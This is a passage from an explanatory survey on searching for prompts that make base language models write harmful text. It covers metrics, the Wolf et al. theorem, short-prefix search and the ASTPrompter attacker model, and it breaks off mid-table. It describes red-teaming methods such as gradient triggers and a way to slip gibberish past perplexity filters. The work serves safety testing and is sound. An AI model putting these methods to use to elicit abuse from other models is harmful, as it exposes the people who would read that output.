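# Searching for worst-case harmful continuations from base language models

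## Base models, their continuations and adversarial search

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but has not gone through post-training, in which developers train a model to follow instructions, hold a conversation and refuse some requests. Given some text, called the prompt, a base model produces more text, called the continuation. Adversarial search on a base model means looking for prompts that make harmful continuations likely. Researchers do this because ordinary tests, which sample continuations of everyday prompts and count the harmful ones, can give a rate close to zero even if some unusual prompt makes the model write abuse or private data almost every time.

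Testing before post-training is useful because some developers publish the weights of their base models, and anyone who downloads them gets a model with no refusal training. Post-training can also hide differences between base models. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) gave a conventionally pretrained model and a safety-pretrained one the same instruction tuning, which included safety examples. Both then scored close to zero on standard tests of harmful compliance, but the gap between them reappeared after a little further training on school mathematics.

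### From next-token probabilities to text

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For any sequence of tokens, it outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters so that the documents in the training corpus become as probable as possible. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, write this standard objective as the log-probability of a document, which splits into one term per token:

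log P(document) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + log P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) + …

Each term in the sum is the log of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. The sum has no term for whether a sentence is kind or cruel. Many developers finish with a shorter stage on selected, higher-quality text, known as annealing or midtraining. For example, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of this kind. A model is still a base model after midtraining.

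The prompt's tokens come first to the right of the vertical bar in the formula, so the probability of every later token is conditional on them. A prompt that looks like a timetable makes more timetable likely, and one laid out as a conversation makes another turn likely. This effect can turn a base model into a chatbot. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested a chatbot that was Gopher, a pretrained model with 280 billion parameters, with a hand-written passage placed before each dialogue.

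Turning probabilities into text takes one more step, called decoding. Take the prompt "The ferry to the island leaves at" and suppose that a model gives "noon" 50 percent, "nine" 30 percent, "dawn" 15 percent and "midnight" 5 percent, with nothing left for other tokens. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, so the ferry leaves at noon every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after one or more settings have reshaped them:

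- Temperature raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Values of T below 1 favor the likely tokens, and values above 1 flatten the differences.
- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens and discards the rest.
- Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

| Decoding setting | noon | nine | dawn | midnight |
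|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, nothing discarded | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 68.5% | 24.7% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| Temperature 2 | 37.9% | 29.4% | 20.8% | 12.0% |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p with p = 0.9 | 52.6% | 31.6% | 15.8% | 0 |
| Greedy | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model is the same in every row, but the probability of drawing "midnight" ranges from zero to about one in eight. Published tests differ in these decoding settings. Korbak and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.7 with top-p at 0.9 and kept continuations between 10 and 128 tokens long, while Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, reported base-model results under top-k decoding. A harm rate is nearly uninterpretable without its decoding settings, and rates measured under different settings can't be used to compare models.

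### Why a base model writes harmful text

A base model can produce harmful text because it imitates its training corpus. Korbak and colleagues note that internet text contains falsehoods, offensive comments, personal information, and low-quality or buggy code, which people would not want a model to reproduce. If such text is a likely continuation of the prompt, the objective above rewards the model for giving it a high probability, even when no user has asked for it.

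Models can also produce harmful text that they did not copy from their training data. He and Glass (2018), in *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models*, trained dialogue models on support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. People in those chats often talk about "killing" (stopping) processes, and they occasionally threaten each other as a joke. After certain inputs, the trained model gave high probability to an explicit threat against the user's life. More than 70 percent of the malicious sentences that He and Glass made likely on this corpus, by their stricter word-by-word criterion, appeared nowhere in the training data, even as part of a longer sentence. He and Glass concluded that training teaches a model "what to say" and never "what not to say." Cleaner sources also help less than one might hope. Sam and colleagues cite earlier work that found harmful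 examples even in web corpora selected for educational value.

A base model also doesn't reliably respond to a request by carrying it out. After a question, it may write an answer or, as a web page might, five more questions. Safety benchmarks made for chatbots therefore suit it poorly. To address this, Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful requests from existing datasets as the openings of texts, which a base model can complete or steer away from.

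### The harms and their scorers

Published tests mostly cover toxicity, leaked personal data and dangerous instructions. Each test needs a scorer, which is a classifier, judge model or human-written rule used to rate how harmful a continuation is.

Toxicity covers insults, threats and profanity, and more loosely any comment rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. Korbak and colleagues scored it as the probability of toxicity given by Detoxify, a classifier trained on online comments. For personal data they used Scrubadub, a program that matches patterns such as email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers and also recognizes names of people, places and organizations. The score is the number of such items it finds per character, so even a harmless news sentence that names a mayor counts as containing personal data.

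Dangerous instructions, such as help with fraud or malware, require more judgment. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a judge model to grade responses on a five-point scale from 0 to 1 and counted scores of 0.75 or above as harmful. O'Brien and colleagues studied a related problem, dangerous biological knowledge, and measured it largely with multiple-choice questions. These questions test what a model can answer rather than how likely it is to write the same information unprompted, so a low score on them is no substitute for sampling continuations.

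### The terms of a measurement

The ferry example can illustrate the remaining definitions if "midnight" stands in for harmful text and each continuation is one token long. The scorer then returns 1 for "midnight" and 0 for anything else.

The elicitation probability of a prompt is the chance that a sampled continuation is harmful. For a prompt c, it is P[h(x, c) = 1], where h is the scorer and x is a continuation sampled from the model's distribution after c. For the ferry prompt, this probability is 5 percent at temperature 1, 0.7 percent at temperature 0.5, and zero under top-k sampling with k = 2.

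The prompt distribution is the stated source of the test prompts, such as opening words drawn at random from a year of ferry timetables. Every average and every claim that something is rare is relative to that source. Given the opening of a fairy tale about a girl who must leave the ball by a certain hour, a model might continue with "midnight" nearly every time, but that opening will almost never appear in a timetable. Whether the prompt matters depends on whether anyone could type it, which can't be determined from the timetables.

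The search budget is the number of prompts, model calls and gradient steps that a search may use. A gradient step calculates how small changes to the input would change the output. Someone who tries 200 prompts and samples 50 continuations of each uses 10,000 model calls. How those calls are divided among prompts also matters. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 5 percent will produce no "midnight" in 50 samples about one time in thirteen, and the searcher will then move on to another prompt. How much we can conclude from a search that found nothing therefore depends on its budget.

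### What developers change in pretraining

Much of the interest in these measurements comes from attempts to make the base model itself safer. A pretraining intervention is a change to the pretraining data or objective with that aim. The main ones are these:

- Filtering removes unwanted text from the corpus before training. O'Brien and colleagues flagged documents with a list of keywords and, in one version, had a small classifier review the flagged ones; a recent industrial case is the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes filtering out sexual content and scrubbing sensitive personal data.
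- Rephrasing rewrites harmful passages so that the facts remain and the text explains the danger, as Maini and colleagues did with LLaMA-3.1-8B, an existing language model with 8 billion parameters.
- Added refusals turn the worst passages into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines; Maini and colleagues also recast these dialogues as articles of moral education.
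- Conditional training puts a marker for "acceptable" or "unacceptable" before each sentence or line, according to a scorer. Korbak and colleagues then generate text from the "acceptable" marker.
- Tagging scatters a warning marker through harmful passages only, and a special decoding method can later drop candidate continuations that make the marker likely.
- Adding favorable text about AI systems is a newer idea, which *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studies as a way to shape how a model behaves when a prompt casts it as an AI assistant.

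These interventions are easy to combine, and most published models use several. Their timing can also vary. Sam and colleagues kept the interventions fixed and started them at the beginning of pretraining, after 20 percent of it, or after 60 percent.

### A short history

Researchers were searching for inputs that elicit harmful output before today's large models existed. In 2018 He and Glass wrote 1,000 malicious sentences and looked for inputs that would make small dialogue models produce them. Under greedy decoding, they found none for the models trained on Ubuntu chats or on recorded telephone conversations. When they looked at sampling probabilities instead, they found that for about half of the malicious sentences, some plausible-looking input made the Ubuntu models assign the sentence a higher average probability per word than the typical real reply in the test data. A year later,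 in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) studied GPT-2, a base model from OpenAI. They used gradients to look for universal triggers, short token sequences that raise harmful output across many different inputs. One gibberish trigger made GPT-2 produce racist text after unrelated input. The search had used only the version with 117 million parameters, but the trigger also worked on the version with 345 million.

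Gibberish prompts don't resemble what people type, so in 2022 Perez and colleagues had one language model write well-formed questions for another and used a classifier to pick out the offensive replies. Their simplest method produced half a million questions, of which 3.7 percent drew offensive replies. Later work estimated the probabilities of outputs too rare to find by plain sampling. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a random prompt from a given distribution leads a model that decodes greedily to produce one particular token. They worked with very small models and with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Angell and colleagues instead held the prompt fixed and sampled the continuation, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Their models had all gone through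 safety training, so the rates they found don't carry over to base models.

### The order of work

The tester should first choose what to measure, because the average over ordinary prompts, the worst prompt that a search can find and the probability of a rare event are different quantities. The tester then sets the rules, which cover the admissible prompts, the scorer, the decoding settings and the budget. It helps to write these down before the search begins, since it is tempting to loosen a rule once a striking result depends on it. After the search has produced candidate prompts, the tester estimates how rare each kind of harm it found is under the stated distribution, and checks with fresh samples and human readers that the continuations are harmful and that the prompt did not simply dictate them. Finally, the tester compares models, using the same rules and budget for each.

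## Why an average rate can hide text that is easy to elicit

Suppose a tester compares two base models on the same prompt distribution. In model A, every prompt has a 0.00009 probability of eliciting a harmful continuation. In model B, one prompt in 10,000 has a probability of 0.9 and the rest have zero. B's average is 0.9 divided by 10,000, which is also 0.00009, but its worst prompt elicits harmful continuations 10,000 times as often as any prompt in A.

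The difference matters to anyone who can choose the prompt. With B's bad prompt, two samples give a 99 percent chance of getting harmful text. With A, even a 90 percent chance takes about 25,600 samples, whichever prompt is used.

An ordinary test can't tell these models apart. If the tester draws 4,096 random prompts and samples one continuation of each, every continuation has a 0.00009 chance of being harmful under either model. The chance of seeing no harm is therefore (1 − 0.00009)^4096, or about 69 percent. For B, this usually happens because the bad prompt was never drawn, which has a 66 percent chance. A single harmful continuation wouldn't show which model was tested either, since A produces one just as often. The tester would have to sample the same prompt again, because the next continuation is harmful with probability 0.9 in B and 0.00009 in A.

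### Ways to turn many scores into one number

Much of the confusion in this area comes from the word "maximum," which can refer to continuations or to prompts. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, made one version standard. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half, and used the first halves as prompts for five pretrained models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3. For every prompt they sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens and scored them with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier. They then reported two numbers:

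- The expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores for a prompt, averaged over all prompts.
- The toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more.

On prompts that were not themselves toxic, GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48. We can't work out the average harm rate from the 0.48 alone. If every prompt had the same elicitation probability, 2.6 percent would be enough to produce a toxicity probability of 0.48. If instead 48 percent of the prompts gave toxic text every time and the rest never did, the average harm rate would be 48 percent.

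Both numbers also rise with the number of samples. With no prompt, GPT-2's expected maximum was 0.44 over 25 continuations and 0.65 over 100. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a later multilingual test, used 10 continuations of up to 512 tokens, so its expected maxima can't be compared with the older ones. It also reported average toxicity, the mean over all continuations of all prompts, which doesn't rise with the number of samples.

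The worst-prompt score takes the maximum over prompts instead. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call a version of it the worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts drawn from a distribution. They also define behavior frequency as the share of prompts whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold. For the two invented models, with a scorer that returns only 0 or 1, the values are as follows.

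| Quantity | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm rate | 0.00009 | 0.00009 |
| Expected maximum over 25 continuations | 0.00225 | 0.0001 |
| Worst-prompt score, if the search covers every prompt | 0.00009 | 0.9 |
| Share of prompts with elicitation probability above 0.5 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Chance of at least one harmful continuation in 4,096, each from a new random prompt | 31% | 31% |

The expected maximum makes A look more than 20 times worse than B, the reverse of the ranking by worst prompt. This happens because the expected maximum is still an average over prompts. Taking 25 samples gives every prompt in A 25 chances to produce harmful text. In B, the extra samples matter only for the one prompt in 10,000 that was already almost certain to produce it. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* describes the expected maximum as the expected toxicity of a model's "worst-case generations." This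 is accurate for generations, but a reader could easily think it also covers the worst prompt.

The last row of the table uses a formula common in this kind of work. If each continuation is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, then all n are harmless with probability (1 − p)^n, and at least one is harmful with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Here p can be the elicitation probability of one prompt sampled n times, or the average harm rate when each continuation has its own random prompt. For a fixed list of different prompts, each with its own p, Jones and colleagues subtract the product of the (1 − p) terms from 1 and call the result the aggregate risk. They found that it can be high even when no single prompt is likely to elicit harm, as with model A under heavy use.

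When n times p is small, the formula gives roughly n times p. Angell and colleagues use that shortcut for a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The product is 1, the expected number of harmful outputs per day. The chance of at least one is only about 63 percent, because some days have two or three and others have none.

### Chance in the prompt and chance in the sampling

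A test of this kind has two sources of chance, the choice of prompt and the sampling of a continuation. With a yes-or-no scorer, the variance of the result is exactly the variance of the elicitation probability p across prompts plus the average of p(1 − p), which comes from sampling. The choice of prompt accounts for none of the variance in model A and 90 percent of it in model B. Greedy decoding removes the sampling part, so every prompt has an elicitation probability of 0 or 1.

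Most published tests vary the prompt and sample each one only once or a few times. Angell and colleagues instead tested five safety-trained models on a fixed set of 313 harmful requests, sampling each request 10,000 times. With one greedy response per request, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave a harmful response to 1.6 percent of the requests. After 10,000 samples, 74.0 percent of the requests had drawn at least one. This Llama model also looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when each request had few samples, but not after 1,000. A request counts toward the 74.0 percent even if only one of its 10,000 responses was harmful, so the figure doesn't mean that the model usually complies. But a single response per prompt is weak evidence of whether that prompt can elicit harmful text.

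The search budget has to cover both the choice of prompts and the sampling of continuations. Suppose the tester of model B spends the same 4,096 model calls on 64 random prompts, with 64 continuations of each. The bad prompt will be among the 64 only 0.6 percent of the time, but when it is, about 58 of its 64 continuations will be harmful, so the tester will easily notice it. Sampling once from each of many prompts is much more likely to include the bad prompt, but a single harmful continuation can look like bad luck. A reasonable compromise is to sample once from many prompts, then resample every prompt that scored high. The fresh samples should be counted separately, because the tester chose those prompts for their high first scores.

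Random sampling is still a poor way to find B's problem at any practical sample size. Even a tester who could measure each prompt's elicitation probability exactly would need about 23,000 random prompts for a 90 percent chance of including the bad one. If the same model were tested repeatedly with 4,096 random prompts each time, the worst-prompt score would be zero about two times out of three and 0.9 otherwise.

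### Why harm gathers on particular prompts

There are reasons to expect real base models to resemble model B more than model A, though B may look contrived. *GLaM* (2021) reports that, for the large pretrained model of that name, the toxicity of continuations closely followed the toxicity of prompts. But in the same data, Gehman and colleagues found a slightly negative correlation between the toxicity of the first and second halves of human-written web sentences. They had chosen the sentences to cover all levels of toxicity, so this may not hold for web text in general.

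Some prompts also elicit very toxic text from many models. Of Gehman and colleagues' 100,000 prompts, 1,225 drew at least one continuation with a toxicity of 0.9 or more from each of the five original models. Many of these prompts were already toxic, but others were innocent phrases that ended after an opening quotation mark or partway through a stock expression. A prompt needed only one such continuation in 25 from each model to be counted, so this doesn't show that any of them had as high an elicitation probability as B's.

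A simple explanation treats the model as a mixture of text sources. Pretraining text comes from recipes, news reports, forums and so on, and the model has to infer from the prompt which kind of document it is continuing. Suppose a toxic source, such as a forum devoted to abuse, makes up 1 part in 10,000 of the mixture (its prior weight), and each sentence of a certain prompt is ten times as likely in that source as in the rest. By Bayes' rule, each sentence multiplies the odds in favor of the toxic source by ten, starting from odds of 1 to 9,999.

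| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of the toxic source |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.1% |
| 4 | 50.0% |
| 5 | 90.9% |
| 6 | 99.0% |

After two sentences, a tester would still see almost nothing wrong. After four, the next sentence is as likely to come from the abusive forum as from all other sources combined. None of the sentences has to be abusive, as long as each is much more common on that forum than elsewhere.

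The same mixture explains how the worst prompt can get worse while the average stays the same. Suppose the toxic source writes harmful text nine times in ten and the other sources never do. With no prompt, the model produces harmful text with probability 0.9 × 1/10,000, or 0.00009, which is the figure for model A. If we sample long prompts from the mixture, about one in 10,000 comes from the toxic source. The elicitation probability is close to 0.9 after such a prompt and close to zero after the others, as in model B. The average is still 0.00009, but the harm is concentrated on fewer prompts. A and B can therefore be the same model, tested once without a prompt and once with long ones.

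### The theorem of Wolf and colleagues

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this argument into a theorem. They assume a function that gives every sentence a behavior score from −1, very bad, to +1, very good, and they describe a model by the expected score of the next sentence it writes. They then write the model's distribution over whole texts as

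P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. After a prompt s, the weight of P₋ becomes

1 / (1 + ((1 − α)/α) × P₊(s)/P₋(s))

which gives the table above when α is 1/10,000 and P₋(s)/P₊(s) grows tenfold with each sentence. The theorem needs three assumptions:

- The weight α is greater than zero.
- The expected score of P₋ is at or below some negative number γ, whatever text came before.
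- When a text comes from P₋, the logarithm of how much likelier its next sentence is under P₋ than under P₊ averages more than some β > 0, however long the text already is. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

Then for any margin ε, however small, there is a prompt that brings the model's expected score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

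(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

With natural logarithms, "ten times likelier" corresponds to a β of about 2.3. If α is 1/10,000 and ε is 0.1, the upper bound on prompt length is 5.6 sentences, so six are enough, which agrees with the table. Shorter prompts may also work.

The bound on prompt length depends on the weight α only through its logarithm. If filtering the pretraining data reduced the toxic source from one part in 10,000 to one in a million and changed nothing else, the average harm rate would fall a hundredfold, but the bound would grow by only two sentences. The theorem still applies unless filtering removes the source completely or changes what it contains, for instance by taking out its worst documents.

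The basic theorem shows only that a prompt that elicits bad behavior exists. Wolf and colleagues extend it to show that most prompts sampled from P₋ elicit this behavior if they are long enough and the log-likelihood ratio doesn't vary too much. The extension doesn't cover most prompts that people type, since ordinary users don't draw their prompts from P₋.

The paper's main experiments used a chat model, but it also tested the pretrained Llama 2 13B on two behaviors, agreeableness and anti-immigration. Because there is no natural way to extract P₋ from a real model, the researchers approximated it with a language model fine-tuned on statements that show the bad behavior. They took prompts from this fine-tuned model, sampled 16 continuations from the pretrained model after each sentence, and classified them by hand. Bad continuations appeared after a single sentence. The others were mostly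 irrelevant to the behavior, since a base model isn't trained to resist. The estimated β was between 1 and 2, which would make each sentence about three to seven times more likely under P₋. For the chat model, β was about five times larger. The paper conjectures that chat training may make bad behavior rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

### How far a real model is such a mixture

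One can split any distribution into two parts, so the theorem depends on what it assumes about those parts. The second assumption is demanding because an abusive forum, for example, would have to stay abusive even after the opening of a cake recipe. Wolf and colleagues also acknowledge that scoring sentence by sentence is a limit, since their guarantee covers the next sentence and not a whole page of instructions.

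In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) object to treating a language model as a generator of single sentences and base their theory on longer fragments. They also conclude that a well-trained pretrained model will reproduce harmful behavior from its corpus, even in response to a direct request. However, the error term in their guarantee is divided by the share of prompts that concern harmful matters. If that share is one in 10,000, the guarantee is 10,000 times weaker than it is for prompts in general. A low average loss over the corpus is therefore weak evidence about the model's behavior on a rare part of it, and the same is true of a low average harm rate.

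A more basic objection is that real models don't update on their prompts as Bayes' rule requires. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of the rule called the martingale property. Under this property, when the order of the data carries no information, a model's prediction shouldn't change on average if the model first generates more data points itself. On simple synthetic data, the property held over short sequences, but the predictions of models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4 drifted over longer ones. The claim that longer prompts leave the average harm rate unchanged depends on this property. In a real model, the average may therefore rise or fall with prompt length, so a tester should measure it at each length rather than assume it is constant.

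Other work suggests that the table is roughly right but that its weights change too quickly. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave instruction-tuned models up to 128 examples of answers in the style of a persona, such as a psychopathic one. The share of matching answers barely moved at first, then rose steeply and leveled off, as the weights in the table do. A statistical model that adds log prior odds and log evidence predicted held-out results with a correlation of 0.98. But the evidence grew more slowly than the number of examples, so each new example counted for less than the last. If the evidence grew with the square root of the number of sentences, for example, the toxic source would need 16 sentences to reach even odds instead of four.

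A close fit doesn't prove that a model works this way internally. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) fitted a Bayesian curve and three alternatives to small models trained on artificial data. All four fitted about equally well within the range of the data, and the Bayesian curve was slightly better at predicting results for long prompts from short ones. The paper also fitted the Bayesian curve to the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Post-training had lowered the prior of harmful behavior, but not how readily the model learned that behavior from examples.

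Together, these results support the mixture as an explanation of why harm concentrates on some prompts and why it can appear suddenly as a prompt gets longer, but they don't justify using the formula to calculate how long a harmful prompt must be for a given model. The theorem also doesn't cover gibberish triggers like the one Wallace and colleagues found, which work in a few tokens and don't resemble text from any source.

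### What the average is good for

The average is often the right number for ordinary use. If a million people each type one prompt from the distribution, A and B both produce about 90 harmful continuations, and a developer estimating how many complaints to expect needs only the average. Even a low average can be too high for a product. *GLaM* notes that one toxic suggestion in 100 is "likely to be very problematic for applications."

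An average also has a margin of error that anyone can calculate. If a test finds no harmful continuation among 4,096 random prompts, the average harm rate is below about 0.07 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A worst-prompt score has no comparable margin. It can only go up as the search continues, so it depends on the search budget and the searcher's skill as well as on the model.

A maximum also doesn't measure frequency. If B's bad prompt made up one prompt in a trillion instead of one in 10,000, the worst-prompt score would still be 0.9, and a million users would almost certainly never see it. Jones and colleagues object that searches that optimize the prompt can find behavior too rare to occur in practice, and can also miss behavior by looking in the wrong place or getting stuck.

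How much the rare prompt matters therefore depends on who is using the model. In an autocomplete tool with ordinary users, one prompt in a trillion can be ignored. When a developer publishes a base model's weights, anyone can search for that prompt and share it, so its rarity in ordinary text no longer protects people. A tester who doesn't know which case applies should report the average harm rate, the worst-prompt score with the search budget used to find it, and the share of prompts above a stated threshold. In the example, that share reveals that B's harm comes from one prompt in 10,000. Jones and colleagues show that testers can forecast this share for far more prompts than they have tested.

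## Deciding which prompts are allowed and what counts as harmful

A worst-prompt score is a maximum over prompts, so it can't be interpreted until the tester decides which prompts the search may try. If the tester allows every prompt, the score won't distinguish safer models from less safe ones, because almost any base model can score close to 1. For example, a prompt that repeats one abusive sentence thirty times will usually get the same sentence again, because the model has learned to continue patterns. The tester also has to define harm carefully, because the search will find whatever text the scorer rates highly, even if no reader would call it harmful.

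### How much a short prefix can force

A ban on repetition wouldn't be enough, because short and strange prompts can also steer a model. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, measured this on three base models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. They took passages of Wikipedia text, chose a target token for each, and searched for up to ten tokens to put in front of the passage so that the target became the most probable next token. For prefixes of four tokens or more they used GCG, a search guided by gradients. The success rate depended on how they chose the target:

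- When the target was the token that really came next in Wikipedia, the search succeeded for over 97 percent of 5,000 passages.
- When it was one of the 75 tokens that the model already ranked highest, the search succeeded at least 85 percent of the time.
- When they drew it evenly from the model's whole ranking, the search succeeded 46 percent of the time for Falcon-7b.

The targets were drawn evenly from Falcon's vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so the model gave almost all of them a very low probability. The most important result for rare harms is that, among the targets the search could reach, unlikely tokens didn't need longer prefixes than likely ones. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after a prefix of four tokens or fewer. A short prefix may therefore produce a token that has a low probability on ordinary text. The search failed on 54 percent of targets, but a better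 search might have succeeded.

These experiments covered single tokens under greedy decoding. The most probable token may have a probability of only 10 percent, and one token is rarely harmful by itself. For longer text, the best argument for limiting prefix length comes from counting. There are 65,536^10, or 2^160, prefixes of ten Falcon tokens, and under greedy decoding each produces one continuation of a given passage. There are 2^800 possible continuations of 50 tokens, so ten-token prefixes can't produce most of them. If a ten-token prefix elicits a coherent page of abuse, most of that page must come from what the model has learned.

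### Choosing the rules

The tester has five main choices to make, and there is something to be said for both sides of each.

| Choice | For the looser rule | For the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Long or short prompts | Real documents are long, and some behavior appears only after several sentences | A short prompt has little room to spell out the harmful text |
| Any tokens or fluent text only | Anyone can paste gibberish into a downloaded model | Ordinary users don't type gibberish, and a filter can reject it |
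| Harmful prompts or harmless ones only | The test shows whether the model steers away from a bad opening | The prompt can't be the source of the harm |
| Gradients, probabilities or samples only | Anyone with the weights has gradients, and a stronger search that finds nothing is better evidence | Many products return only text |
| Free or fixed decoding settings | Whoever runs the weights picks the settings | Rates under different settings aren't comparable |

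The right column suits a product that ordinary users reach through a text box, and the middle column suits a base model with public weights. Most of these rules also have a complication that only shows up in practice.

Limits on prompt length usually count tokens, but models split text into tokens differently. Bhargava and colleagues note that Llama's vocabulary is about half the size of Falcon's, which makes scores hard to compare across the two families. A character limit is fairer in that case.

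Testers usually measure fluency by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 20 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a draw from 20 equally likely options. Because perplexity depends on an average, a long ordinary passage can hide a short trigger. Suppose the average negative log-probability may not exceed 4, and a 40-token prompt has 36 ordinary tokens that average 3 and four gibberish tokens that average 12. The whole prompt averages 3.9 and passes. A second limit on the average over any four or five consecutive tokens would catch the gibberish.

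Testers often overlook a middle case, access to probabilities, which lets them calculate the chance of a particular harmful sentence even when it is too rare to appear in samples. The rules should also ban control tokens, such as the marker that conditional training puts before unacceptable text.

Decoding settings can even change which model looks safest. Sam and colleagues tested their base models under top-k sampling and under SafeBeam, the decoding method used with tagging. The safest models under top-k were those whose safety interventions began 20 or 60 percent of the way through pretraining, but under SafeBeam the safest was the model whose interventions began at the start. Anyone who downloads the weights can decode without SafeBeam and lose its benefit. For public weights, a reasonable approach is to fix a short list of decoding settings in advance and report the result for each.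 If the searcher may also choose the settings, each extra setting should count toward the search budget, because it is another chance to find a higher maximum.

### When the prompt supplies the harm

A base model given an angry letter to a ferry company, full of insults, will probably continue with more insults, because such letters rarely turn polite halfway through. This is the echo problem, in which a toxic prompt gets a toxic continuation. A search that is allowed to use toxic prompts will soon exploit this, and its results will then mainly show that the model stays on topic.

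The tester should first make sure that the scorer isn't rating the prompt. Some software returns the prompt and the continuation as one piece of text, so the tester should remove the prompt's tokens before scoring the continuation. It then helps to score the prompt alone, the continuation alone, and the two together. A result counts as a success only if the prompt scores low and the continuation scores high.

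The joint score is still useful because some text is harmful only when the prompt and continuation are read together. If the prompt asks whether the crew should throw the passengers overboard and the continuation is "Yes, all of them," neither half looks bad to a classifier that sees it alone. But a high joint score doesn't show which half caused it, so the tester should report these cases separately and have someone read them.

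If prompts count as harmless when they score below 0.5 for toxicity, the search will tend to end up with prompts that score 0.49. The limit for prompts should therefore be much lower than the threshold for harmful continuations, for instance 0.1 against 0.5. A low score can also be misleading. Gehman and colleagues' data includes half-finished phrases that the classifier scored as harmless, although a person could have guessed the next word. Someone should therefore read the winning prompts as well as the continuations.

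### ASTPrompter and the case for likely prompts

*ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) builds a preference for likely prompts into the search. The idea comes from adaptive stress testing, which engineers use to look for likely ways a system such as a self-driving car could fail. One language model, the attacker, learns to write text that leads a base model, the defender, to continue with unsafe text. Each attack starts from a Reddit comment that a safety classifier has rated as probably safe. The attacker and defender then take turns continuing the text, attacker first, for up to three rounds.

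If s is the text so far, a is what the attacker adds and s′ is the defender's continuation, the attacker's reward is

α × U(s′) + ζ × U(a, s′) + γ × log P(a | s) / length of a

U is the probability of unsafe content according to Llama Guard 3, the same safety classifier. The first term scores the continuation alone, and the second scores it together with the attacker's text. P(a | s) is the probability the defender assigns to the attacker's text, so the last term is minus the log-perplexity of that text. The weights α, ζ and γ balance the terms. During training, the attacker writes two versions of its text, the defender continues both, and a preference-learning method pushes the attacker toward the version with the higher reward. Training requires samples and token probabilities from the defender, but no gradients from the defender or the classifier.

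In the main experiment, both models started as Llama-3.1 8B. Hardy and colleagues compared the trained attacker with four other sources of attacking text and counted a text as unsafe if it scored above 0.5. The perplexities here are converted from the average logarithms they report.

| Source of the attacking text | Perplexity | Continuation alone unsafe | Attack and continuation together unsafe |
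|---|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | 39 | 39.0% | 57.1% |
| Llama fine-tuned on toxic web text | 34 | 7.4% | 19.0% |
| Llama with no extra training | 21 | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier trained attacker | 83 | 5.7% | 13.0% |
| BAD, a set of human-written attacks | 72 | 3.0% | 2.7% |

Judged by the continuation alone, ASTPrompter's success rate is 5.3 times that of the next best method. Each figure comes from a single run, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be luck. Hardy and colleagues' claim that their method beats every baseline on likelihood is weaker, because two of the four baselines produced text with lower perplexity. The attacker's tokens are on average about 1.8 times less probable than the untrained Llama's. Over 20 tokens, that multiplies to a factor of roughly 160,000, so the attacks are still rare, even though they are fluent and unremarkable.

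The method also solves only part of the echo problem. Hardy and colleagues filtered the Reddit comments for safety but not the text that the attacker added, and the second term of the reward is higher when the attacker's own text is unsafe. The attackers learned to bring up politics, sex and profanity. In at least 18 percent of cases, the classifier flagged the combined text but not the continuation alone. The 39.0 percent figure is therefore the better measure of the defender's behavior, though it also includes continuations of text that was already unsafe.

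Another experiment suggests how much this matters. Hardy and colleagues trained four base models as attackers, each against a copy of itself, then tested every attacker against every defender. The table gives the average unsafety score of the continuation alone.

| Attacker | Llama-3.1 8B defends | Mistral 7B defends | Qwen 7B defends | TinyLlama defends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
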